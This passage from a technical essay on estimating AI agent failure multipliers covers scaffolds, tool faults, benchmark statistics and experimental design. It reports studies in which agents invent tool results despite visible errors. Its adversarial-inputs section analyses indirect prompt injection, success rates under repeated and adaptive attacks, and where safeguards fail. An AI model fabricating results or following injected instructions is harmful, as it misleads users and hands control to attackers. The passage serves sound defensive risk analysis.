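Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, describe a scaffold as three procedures in a loop. The first builds the context that the model will see. The model replies with an action, and the second procedure carries it out, collects the result and updates the stored history. The third decides whether to stop. Each part of this work can prevent failures or cause them:

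| Function | How it can prevent failures | How it can cause them |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what the model sees | Leaves out irrelevant text | Drops a result the model still needs |
| Running tools | Provides current data and exact calculations | Calls the wrong tool or damages its output |
| Returning errors | Tells the model what to fix | Hides the error or ends the run |
| Retrying | Gets past a brief outage | Repeats a hopeless call until the budget runs out |
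| Storing notes | Keeps the plan available during a long task | Carries an early mistake forward |
| Stopping | Ends a loop | Cuts off unfinished work |

Wang and colleagues found that hiding tools behind a search function, which is meant to save context, could instead increase token use or reduce accuracy.

### Rewording and tool faults together

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested agents with repeated runs, reworded instructions and injected tool faults. The 20 tasks cover scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping. In one, the agent must book a customer the cheapest flight from London to Paris. Software checks the final state of the records, so the agent can use any sequence of steps to reach it.

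Gupta ran Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o in two scaffolds. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the model reviews its own failures. Each agent attempted every task twice at each of three levels of rewording, both with and without faults, for a total of 480 runs per model. At the fault level tested, 15% to 20% of tool calls went wrong. Some timed out or hit a rate limit, where a service temporarily refuses further requests. Others returned partial data, old data or data in a changed format. Another 320 runs compared types of fault.

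As expected, repetition lowered the measured reliability. Without faults, ReAct succeeded in 87.5% of single runs on travel tasks, but two runs both succeeded only 75% of the time. Rewording lowered Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1% and GPT-4o's from 95.0% to 88.8%.

Gupta reports that Gemini succeeded 84.0% of the time with rewording and faults together, against 96.9% with neither. The failure rate therefore rises from 3.1% to 16%, a multiplier of about 5, compared with 3.8 for rewording alone. Checking whether the effects multiply also requires the effect of faults alone, but the paper has conflicting figures for that. In one place, faults lower ReAct's success rate by 7.5 points and Reflexion's by 10, exactly the same as the drops from rewording. In the comparison of fault types, agents facing a mix of faults still succeeded 96.25% of the time, less than a point below the baseline.

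The predicted failure rate for both conditions together depends heavily on which answer is right:

| Rule | If faults alone cost 0.6 points | If faults alone cost 8.75 points |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the probability | 14% | 45% |
| Multiply the odds | 14% | 36% |
| Add the increases | 12.5% | 21% |

The reported 16% is above every prediction in the first column and below every prediction in the second, so the experiment can't show whether the effects multiply.

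The percentages also don't fit the run counts. Each combination of wording and fault level had 80 runs per model, or 40 pairs of runs, and neither 84.0% nor 96.9% corresponds to a whole number of either. The 96.9% does match 155 successes in 160 runs, which is the number of runs with the original wording when those with and without faults are combined. If that is the source of the figure, it isn't a fault-free baseline, because it includes runs with faults.

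The differences between fault types are also small. Agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with timeouts only and 93.75% with rate limits only, a gap of 4 runs in 80. They did better with mixed faults than with rate limits alone, but only by two runs, and a mix of mild and severe faults should do less harm than severe faults alone. The result is therefore weak evidence for Gupta's suggestion that mixed faults may partly cancel.

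Gupta advises developers to expect an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark to succeed 70% to 80% of the time in production. This implies multiplying benchmark success rates by 0.78 to 0.89, but 20 simulated tasks are limited evidence for such a general rule.

### Faults that agents don't notice

ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults in Gupta's tests, and Reflexion from 35 of 52. That difference could be chance, but *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) also found that reflection alone doesn't make recovery reliable. Agents sometimes invented a result even when the tool's error message was in their context. A silent fault, such as a truncated result, gives the agent no error message to reflect on.

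Silent faults seem to be a common cause of failure. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) injected 12 types of fault, and their five agents each passed between 77 and 105 of 120 scenarios. The agents usually failed by confidently using incorrect tool output, and seldom crashed.

### Brief faults and lasting ones

A retry helps only if the fault has cleared by the second attempt. In this invented example, an agent needs 10 successful tool calls to finish a task, and faults are brief and independent.

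| Chance that a call fails | Task failure rate without retries | Task failure rate with one retry per call |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 65% | 9.6% |
| Multiplier | 3.6 | 24 |

Retrying makes the agent much more reliable in both rows, but it raises the multiplier for the worse connection from 3.6 to 24. An engineer who compared only multipliers would choose the less reliable scaffold. If the faults persist, retrying doesn't help, and the failure rates stay at 18% and 65%.

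In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) studied mostly lasting faults. They collected failure reports from 1,774 open-source projects that supply tools to agents, then injected faults in the proportions they found. In 91% of the reports, the tool stayed broken until someone repaired it. As the researchers acknowledge, bug reports probably overrepresent lasting faults, because people are less likely to report a problem that goes away.

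They ran 25 tasks with two sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss in three scaffolds, for 1,350 runs in total. A language model judged the results. Faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, a far larger effect than Gupta found using faults that were often temporary.

The multiplier again depends on what counts as a failure. Most runs finished despite the faults, even if the answers were poor. The share of unfinished runs rose from 0.9% to 4.4% for the smaller model, a multiplier of 5, and from 3.1% to 8.9% for the larger one, a multiplier of 2.9. The smaller model has the larger multiplier even though its share rose by fewer percentage points, but its baseline is only two unfinished runs. Iannillo and colleagues found no sign that the larger model kept more of its original score under faults, though their data can't exclude a modest benefit.

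Scores fell least in the LangChain scaffold and by almost a point more in the other two. Iannillo and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. MCPBench, one of the other two scaffolds, encountered an average of 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain. Faults have more chances to occur when a scaffold makes more tool calls, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference in score drops comes from error handling.

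### One model with scores of 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules and goals. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives results for one model in two scaffolds. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long histories.

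| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort makes a large difference in the first scaffold and very little in the second, so an effort multiplier measured in one would be wrong for the other. Part of this pattern may be a ceiling effect, since a score of 97% leaves little room for improvement.

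OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offers an explanation based on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and removed the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra also support this explanation.

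The scores measure Relative Human Action Efficiency, not success rates. This metric compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, which ARC Prize sets for each level at the median number of actions among people who completed it. A model can solve a level and still lose points by taking too many actions. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, although people can solve every game.

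The shortfall from 100% combines unsolved levels with levels solved slowly, so it is not a failure probability. Dividing Astra's shortfall of 37.3 points in one scaffold by its shortfall of 0.1 in the other would give a multiplier of 373, but this would not be an error ratio. To get an error ratio, an analyst would have to count the unsolved levels in each scaffold.

News reports also mixed up the effects of the model and the scaffold. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

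### How much comes from the model, the scaffold and the pairing

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. On a web-browsing benchmark, Anthropic's Claude models did better in the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Specialised scaffolds usually beat general ones, winning 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing scientific papers and 11 of 12 on fixing software.

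In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 29,923 runs from this leaderboard, which by then covered 54 models (counting each reasoning setting separately) and 13 scaffolds. They estimated how much each source of variation changes the log-odds of success. The last column below converts one standard deviation into an odds ratio.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation of log-odds | Odds ratio |
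|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.78 | 2.2 |
| Scaffold | 0.79 | 2.2 |
| Pairing of model and scaffold | 0.36 | 1.4 |
| Pairing of scaffold and benchmark | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Pairing of scaffold and task | 1.03 | 2.8 |
| Task | 2.41 | 11 |

The model and the scaffold appear to matter equally, but the scaffold's standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.06 to 1.74. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, so it is hard to tell a good scaffold from an easy benchmark.

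The variation between tasks is a bigger problem for a table of multipliers. Suppose a scaffold doubles the odds of success on average. If its effects vary by benchmark and task as much as these estimates suggest, it would still lower the odds on nearly 3 tasks in 10.

Wang and colleagues tested every combination of five open models and five scaffolds on all 107 of their medical tasks, three times each. The scaffold and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in outcomes. This share depends on which models are tested, and would probably be smaller if they differed more in ability. The scaffolds usually differed more in how often they produced an answer than in their scores on the questions they all answered.

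The difference between two scaffolds running the same model depended on the task. Google's Gemma4-26B averaged 0.77 in the Codex scaffold and 0.49 in ZeroClaw when finding facts in long patient histories, but 0.09 and 0.08 respectively on clinical calculations.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined public results on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. The typical gap between the best and worst scaffolds for a given model was 15.6 percentage points, compared with 12.0 points between models on a given scaffold. Repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold differed by 5.4 points, so part of both gaps comes from noise or undisclosed changes.

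A formula that adds one effect for the model and one for the scaffold explained 98.9% of the variation in a subset of these results. This is weak evidence that the pairing of model and scaffold hardly matters, because the formula fits 16 numbers to only 20 results and would fit closely almost regardless of how much pairings matter. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found signs of a pairing effect in a small test of three models and four scaffolds. A scaffold that supplied worked examples was joint best for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but second worst for Claude Haiku 4.5. The test had only 15 tasks, so a difference of one or two could easily be chance.

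### Tool access as a switch

A broken tool can make failure nearly certain on a task that requires it, but hardly matter on a task the model can do without it. In the study by Iannillo and colleagues, faults cut scores by 97% on a task that used live data about games, but by only 19% on unit conversion. In one run, the model did all the conversions from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task.

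Suppose an agent fails 10% of its tasks with a working browser, and then the browser becomes unavailable. If 5% of the tasks need the browser, the failure rate rises to 14.5%, a multiplier of about 1.5. If 40% need it, the rate rises to 46%, a multiplier of 4.6. The multiplier depends mostly on the mix of tasks. An engineer would do better to sort tasks by whether they need the tool, and assign near-certain failure to the ones that need it when the tool is unavailable.

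Losing a tool can also change how an agent fails. An agent that was following a procedure may start guessing from memory or inventing results. This resembles a change of control mode in CREAM more than a higher rate of the same errors.

Fault rates are closer to an ordinary graded factor. An engineer can estimate them from logs and vary them in a test while keeping the model and tasks fixed. But the multiplier applies only to a given number of tool calls, retry policy and mix of brief and lasting faults, so anyone reporting it has to state those conditions too.

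Mismatched response formats can also affect a measurable share of runs. In one benchmark that Kapoor and colleagues used, the instructions told agents to return a blank if they couldn't find the answer, but the scaffold told them to return an answer and set a separate marker to "false". Some models therefore returned an explanation of why they hadn't answered, which counted as a wrong answer. An engineer could count these cases and remove them by changing one instruction.

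It is safer to treat the model and scaffold as a single component and measure its nominal failure rate than to give the whole scaffold one multiplier for use with any model, an approach that has little support. Hardy and colleagues found that benchmark rankings of fixed model-scaffold pairs were very reliable (0.94 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect), but rankings of the underlying models were much less so (0.15 to 0.84). Any change to the scaffold then requires a new measurement, as a new model version does.

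## Adversarial inputs

Adversarial inputs are a problem for multipliers because a multiplier is the average effect of a condition that arises regardless of its effect. Accidental rewordings and natural distribution shifts arise this way, as do tool timeouts, which can happen whether or not the agent needs the tool's result. An attacker, however, chooses an input because it makes the agent fail, and tries another if it doesn't.

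The main adversarial threat to agents is indirect prompt injection. NIST, the American standards institute, describes this as an attack in which someone inserts malicious instructions into data that an agent may read, such as an email, a website or a code repository. The attack succeeds if the agent follows those instructions.

### Average and worst case

Suppose a component fails 1% of the time on 999 out of every 1,000 possible wordings of a request, and 90% of the time on the remaining one. The failure rate is 1.09% across wordings picked at random, but 90% for an attacker who knows the bad wording.

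The average failure rate and the attacker's rate can also change separately. Halving the failure rate of the 999 ordinary wordings would cut the average almost in half and leave the attacker's rate at 90%. Fixing the one bad wording would hardly change the average but would force the attacker to use the next-worst one.

Real attackers seldom know the worst input and have to search for it. Their success rate therefore depends on how many attempts they make, how skilled they are and what they learn from each failed attempt. A multiplier for "hostile input" means little without a stated level of attacker effort.

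### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a probability p = 1% of succeeding, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The table compares this with the chance under a safeguard that halves p.

| Attempts | p = 1% | p = 0.5% | Multiplier for the safeguard |
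|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.9% | 0.51 |
| 100 | 63% | 39% | 0.62 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 91.8% | 0.92 |

The same safeguard halves the risk from an attacker who tries once and does very little against one who tries 500 times.

Measured success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. For a 4.7% success rate per attempt, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

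The likely reason is that some targets are much harder to break than others. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1.99% of the time against half the targets and 0.01% of the time against the other half, for an average of 1%. After 100 attempts per target, the attacker has broken 87% of the easy targets but only 1% of the hard ones. That is 44% overall, compared with 63% if every target had a 1% success rate. After 1,000 attempts, the overall figure is only 55%, because almost all the remaining targets are hard.

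Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when this produces a regular curve. They used existing data on repeated attempts to make several models, including versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini, answer 159 harmful requests. On each request, the chance that every attempt fails shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. But the average success rate across requests followed a power law:

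−ln(average success rate) ≈ a × k^(−b)

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, for large k, success follows a power law only if enough targets have success rates close to zero, and that the density of such targets determines the exponent b. Consistent with this, Llama 3 8B's curve rose faster than a power law. Attackers broke it on every request within the allowed attempts, so it had no group of very hard targets.

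The Opus 4.5 figures fit this pattern fairly closely. The left side of the equation falls by a factor of 2.8 from one attempt to ten, and by a factor of 2.4 from ten to 100. With an exact power law, the two factors would be equal.

### Success rates in system cards

Anthropic's system cards, which report on the testing of its new models, now give prompt-injection results by number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

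For its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used 1,130 attacks that had worked well across many models. The attacks came from a project that built on a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). The last column below is calculated from the formula.

| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts | 15 attempts if all targets were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
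| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

Sol was roughly 15 times as vulnerable as Opus 5 when an attacker had one attempt, and roughly 10 times as vulnerable when the attacker had fifteen. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested Sol through OpenAI's public service, which may have had some, so the comparison isn't exact.

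The card also gives results for attackers who refine their attacks. For Opus 5 with reasoning turned on, they were:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Graphical interface | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
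| Web browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The safeguards inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In the browser test, a second program also blocks dangerous actions.

The success rates per attempt for coding and the graphical interface are almost the same, but the risks are very different. With the graphical interface, all of the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 attempts came from a single scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded. No attempts succeeded in the other 13 scenarios. Safeguards roughly halved the number of successful attempts on the graphical interface, but attacks on the vulnerable scenario still sometimes succeeded, so the safeguards' multiplier is about 0.5 per attempt and 1 per scenario.

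The effects of other conditions also differ between settings. Turning on reasoning lowered the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding (odds ratio 0.36) but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser (odds ratio 2.1). Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, was slightly more robust than Opus 5 in coding but eight times as vulnerable in the browser without safeguards. Its attack success rate there, 29.7%, was also far above the 5.9% that VentureBeat reports for the earlier Mythos Preview, so newer models aren't always safer.

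According to the same article, OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 instead reported a robustness score against attacks OpenAI already knew. An analyst can't convert such a score into a success rate for a determined attacker.

Independent results cover more developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that prompt injection succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker gives some other results as the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so readers have to check the number of attempts before comparing figures.

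### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Anthropic warns in its card that a fixed set of known attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because developers can train against those attacks while others still work. OpenAI reports in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models have already saturated the common robustness tests, and that it trained an automated attacker to find new weaknesses.

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a defence that reduced the average success rate of ready-made attacks to under 0.5%. Attackers who kept revising their attempts, about 250 times each, broke up to 10% of 40 test tasks. The researchers had chosen those tasks because simple attacks had broken them on an unprotected model, so the choice of tasks explains part of the difference.

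The researchers also found that a larger collection of successful attacks isn't necessarily better for training. They trained one copy of a small model on 7,132 attacks and another on 4,282. In the worst results against each copy, new attacks broke 19 of 40 tasks for the first and 11 of 40 for the second. The researchers attribute this at least partly to near-duplicates in the larger collection. Near-duplicates also make risk harder to estimate, since 1,000 attempts that repeat a few ideas provide much less evidence of safety than 1,000 different ones.

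An attacker's cumulative chance of success rises faster if the attacker learns from earlier attempts. In a hypothetical case, an attacker has a 0.1% chance of success on each of the first 50 attempts, then learns enough to have a 5% chance on each of the next 50. The chance of at least one success in the 100 attempts is 93%, but an analyst who extrapolated the 0.1% rate from the first 50 would estimate 9.5%.

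Anthropic's tests may overstate or understate how often real attacks would succeed. In the coding test, the attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios, which most real attackers cannot do, and made 200 attempts with no risk of detection. But it had practised against earlier models, so an attacker trained directly on Opus 5 might do better.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries and then release it to users who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme-value statistics, the study of the largest values in a sample, to predict failures that a small test would probably miss.

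They start from the elicitation probability, the share of a model's replies to one query that show the unwanted behaviour. A query that gets a harmful reply 1 time in 10,000 looks safe if the tester samples one reply, but its elicitation probability is still measurable. Let Q(n) be the level that only 1 query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−d)

They estimate c and d from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. For a simplified example with two points, suppose 1 query in 100 exceeds 0.0001 and 1 in 1,000 exceeds 0.001. The left side falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor twice more gives 3.89, so the worst query in 100,000 should have an elicitation probability of about 2%.

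Jones and colleagues tested this on queries that sought information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest among 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

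However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so even large proportional errors were usually small in absolute terms.

In a smaller experiment using complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would produce harmful instructions in more than half of its replies. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often different standing instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or similar actions in multiple-choice questions. Their worst-case forecasts had an average error of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

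The method predicts the highest value among random draws, which suits ordinary use at large scale. It doesn't cover an attacker who adapts, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, and they tested it only on new queries that came from the same source as the old ones and were at most 1,000 times as numerous. A deliberate search for bad inputs can misrepresent ordinary use, because it may find failures too rare ever to come up or miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

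### Hostile acts in a risk model

The simplest option is to leave attacks out. Human reliability analysis mostly does this, and none of SPAR-H's eight factors or CREAM's nine conditions covers sabotage or deliberate deception of the operators. Leaving attacks out may be reasonable for an AI component that reads only its owner's documents, but if an agent reads strangers' emails, the resulting failure rate applies only when nobody attacks.

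Another option is to give attacks their own branch in the event tree, with a frequency and a success rate for each level of effort. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) assesses the likelihood of a threat and the vulnerability of the target separately. *MAGIC* (2022), a model of cyber risk, allows for repeated attempts and gives each one a success probability that depends on how mature the organisation's security is. This probability follows an S-shaped curve and never reaches 0 or 1.

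Opus 5's results in coding illustrate the calculation. Suppose, using invented frequencies, that an agent faces 100 casual attackers a year who try once each and 5 persistent ones who try 200 times each. Without safeguards, the casual attackers succeed 100 × 0.0056 = 0.56 times a year and the persistent ones 5 × 13/40 = 1.6 times, so fewer than 5% of the attackers cause about three-quarters of the successful attacks. Using the single-attempt rate for all 105 attackers would give 0.59 successful attacks a year instead of 2.2. With safeguards, the total falls to 0.68.

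Analysts can also use a worst-case bound, assuming that any attack succeeds and limiting the damage, for instance by requiring a person to approve payments. This avoids predicting the attacker's skill, but it treats a model that attackers break 2% of the time the same as one they break 94% of the time. A bound based on test results would partly account for robustness. No attacks succeeded in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios with safeguards, so the true share of breakable scenarios is probably below 2.3%. But that bound holds only for similar scenarios and attackers, and a new kind of attack could suddenly invalidate it.

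### Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence

Security analysts often calculate risk by multiplying threat (how likely an attack is), vulnerability (how likely it is to succeed) and consequence (how much harm it does). In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) criticised this formula as a basis for protecting American infrastructure against terrorism. One of his objections is that the formula ignores correlations between the terms, so it can rank two risks in the wrong order.

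Suppose two agents each face 10 attacks a year, and every successful attack does equal harm. Attacks on agent A succeed 40% of the time during the half of the year when its safeguards are off for maintenance, and never otherwise, for an average of 20%. Attacks on agent B always succeed 30% of the time. Multiplying the number of attacks by the average success rate gives 2 successful attacks a year for A and 3 for B, so B gets priority. But if attackers wait until A's safeguards are off, A suffers 4 successful attacks and should have had priority.

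SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes Cox describing his alternative, a two-level model. The defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses a defence with those responses in mind. Suppose attacks through email succeed 30% of the time and attacks through web pages 20%, so every attacker uses email. A new filter would reduce the email rate to 5%. If attackers kept using email, the filter would cut successful attacks by five-sixths. But attackers who can switch to web pages would still succeed 20% of the time, a reduction of only a third.

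Other risk analysts defended the formula as a useful way to set priorities. They objected that small examples don't prove the alternative methods would work on real terrorism problems. The critics replied that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Both points seem right. An example like the one above shows that the formula can give the wrong ranking, but not how often it does. A two-level model requires information about the attacker's aims and knowledge, which is hard to get.

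For AI agents, vulnerability is the easiest of the three terms to measure, because testers can attempt thousands of attacks without harming anyone. These tests can't measure how often real attacks occur, and that frequency may change once a developer publishes a system card showing where a model is weakest.

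## Experiments that would estimate AI multipliers

Most experiments on AI failure rates change one or two conditions at a time, and each defines failure in its own way. To estimate multipliers that can be combined, an engineer would have to vary several conditions together on the same tasks, with one definition of failure. A hypothetical example is an agent that reads a building's maintenance logs and files work orders asking technicians to inspect or repair machines.

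### Defining the failure and the conditions

IBM researchers Zhou and Patel (2026) built a similar agent, described in *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*. They tested it on records from 11 chillers, the machines that cool a building's water. People had written the work orders by hand, often in jargon and without standard labels, so the researchers drew up 137 codes for types of failure and maintenance.

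For the invented agent, a case is one breakdown with its log entries and a request to deal with it. A run starts with one case and a fresh copy of the work-order database, and ends when the agent stops or has made 30 tool calls. The run succeeds if the database then contains exactly one new order, with the right machine, failure code and priority, and no other changes; otherwise it fails. Gupta used a similar check on the final state of the records.

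Two engineers should independently decide the right code for each case and settle their differences before the first run, because with 137 codes even experts will sometimes disagree. If a language model chose the codes instead, it might make the same mistakes as the agent, and some wrong orders would count as correct. Finding enough cases should be possible, since *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for industrial maintenance agents, has 4,392 work-order records.

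The engineer then picks a reference condition and an adverse level for each of five factors:

| Factor | Reference level | Adverse level |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Full sentences | Hasty typing with the same information |
| Vocabulary of the log | The site's own abbreviations | Another site's abbreviations |
| Log length | 2,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens, with added entries about other machines |
| Reasoning budget | The usual limit | A quarter of the usual limit |
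| Tools | No faults | 10% of calls time out |

Each factor can vary without changing the breakdown or the right answer. The second row therefore swaps abbreviations instead of using a different type of machine, which would require different cases. The list excludes hostile inputs because testing them requires counting an attacker's attempts.

### All 32 combinations, or half of them

A full factorial design with five two-level factors runs all 2⁵, or 32, combinations. Running each of 200 cases three times per combination takes 19,200 runs. Each factor is at each of its levels in half of the runs. Tools, for example, are faulty in half and sound in the other half. Every run therefore contributes to the estimates for all five factors.

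Changing one factor at a time would require only six combinations. But with the same total number of runs, each estimate would compare 3,200 runs with 3,200, instead of 9,600 with 9,600. This design would also miss interactions. As *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) points out, if two components help only when combined, removing or adding one at a time won't reveal it.

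Full factorial experiments on this scale already exist. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) tested eight models under each of 64 combinations of conditions, for a total of 84,540 runs, or about 165 per model and combination. Those runs measured whether an agent would wait for a reward, a fairly simple task. If each run cost $100, the 19,200 runs for the work-order agent would cost $1.9 million.

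A fractional factorial design runs only some of the combinations. The engineer could keep the 16 with an even number of adverse levels (none, two or four), but some effects would then be impossible to tell apart. In this half, the interaction between request and tools can't be separated from the three-way interaction of the other factors, and each factor's own effect can't be separated from a four-way interaction. Engineers usually accept this because they expect three-way and four-way interactions to be small.

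This half also contains no combination with exactly one adverse level. It includes the reference condition, but the engineer never observes the effect of a faulty tool alone and has to infer it from the fitted model. Adding the five missing combinations, for a total of 21, would fix this. The simulator study did something similar with four factors. It ran 8 of the 16 combinations, then added the one predicted from the results to be best, which was not among those 8.

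Running only eight of the 32 combinations would be much riskier. In one such design, tools are faulty exactly when the request and the log length are both at their reference levels or both adverse. If hasty requests cause extra failures only with long logs, all of those extra failures occur in runs with faulty tools, and the analysis will attribute part of them to the tools.

### Why every condition should use the same cases

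Some cases are much harder than others, so if the engineer used one set with sound tools and another with faulty tools, a difference in failure rate could come from the cases. Using the same cases in both conditions largely removes this effect.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, introduced this and other methods from experimental science to the testing of language models, at a time when many developers reported scores without any margin of error. For average scores A and B on the same n questions, the variance of the difference is

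(variance of A's scores + variance of B's scores − 2 × their covariance) / n

The covariance is large when the same questions are hard for both A and B. Miller gives an example in which scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and correlate at 0.5, and says that pairing reduces the variance by a third. The correct reduction is half, because the unpaired variance is 1/6 and twice the covariance is 1/12. The same error raises his estimate of the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time from 727 to 969.

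Miller also advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, just to get steadier results. The work-order agent should be tested at the temperature it will use in service, since a different one could change the failure rate.

Service quality may also vary from day to day. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes how defence testers allow for such daily differences in their statistical models. The engineer should also run every condition each day, so that a bad day affects all of the conditions.

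### Repeated runs of one case

Ten runs of one case provide less information than ten independent results. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, includes data from models that attempted tasks from the GAIA benchmark about ten times each. On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time, so after two failures, another eight add little information.

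If each case has m runs and the results of any two runs of a case correlate at r, the number of independent runs they are worth is roughly

total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 100 cases, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.8 between runs of the same case, the 1,000 runs provide as much information as 1,000 / 8.2, or about 122, independent runs. Cases from the same machine may also be related, because they share a history and the same technicians' writing habits. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the margin of error. An engineer with records from only 11 chillers should therefore focus more on finding other chillers than on adding runs.

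Repeated runs still have some use. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separate the variation between questions from the variation between runs of one question. NIST's summary of their work, *New Report*, compares two tasks, reading simple tables and judging logical arguments, on which a group of models averaged about 83%. Results on the table task varied more between questions but less between runs of the same question. More questions would therefore help most with the table task, while extra runs would be relatively more useful for the logic task.

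### The mixed logistic model

A mixed logistic model estimates all the factors together and gives each case its own difficulty:

ln(odds of failure) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + ... + b₅x₅ + u

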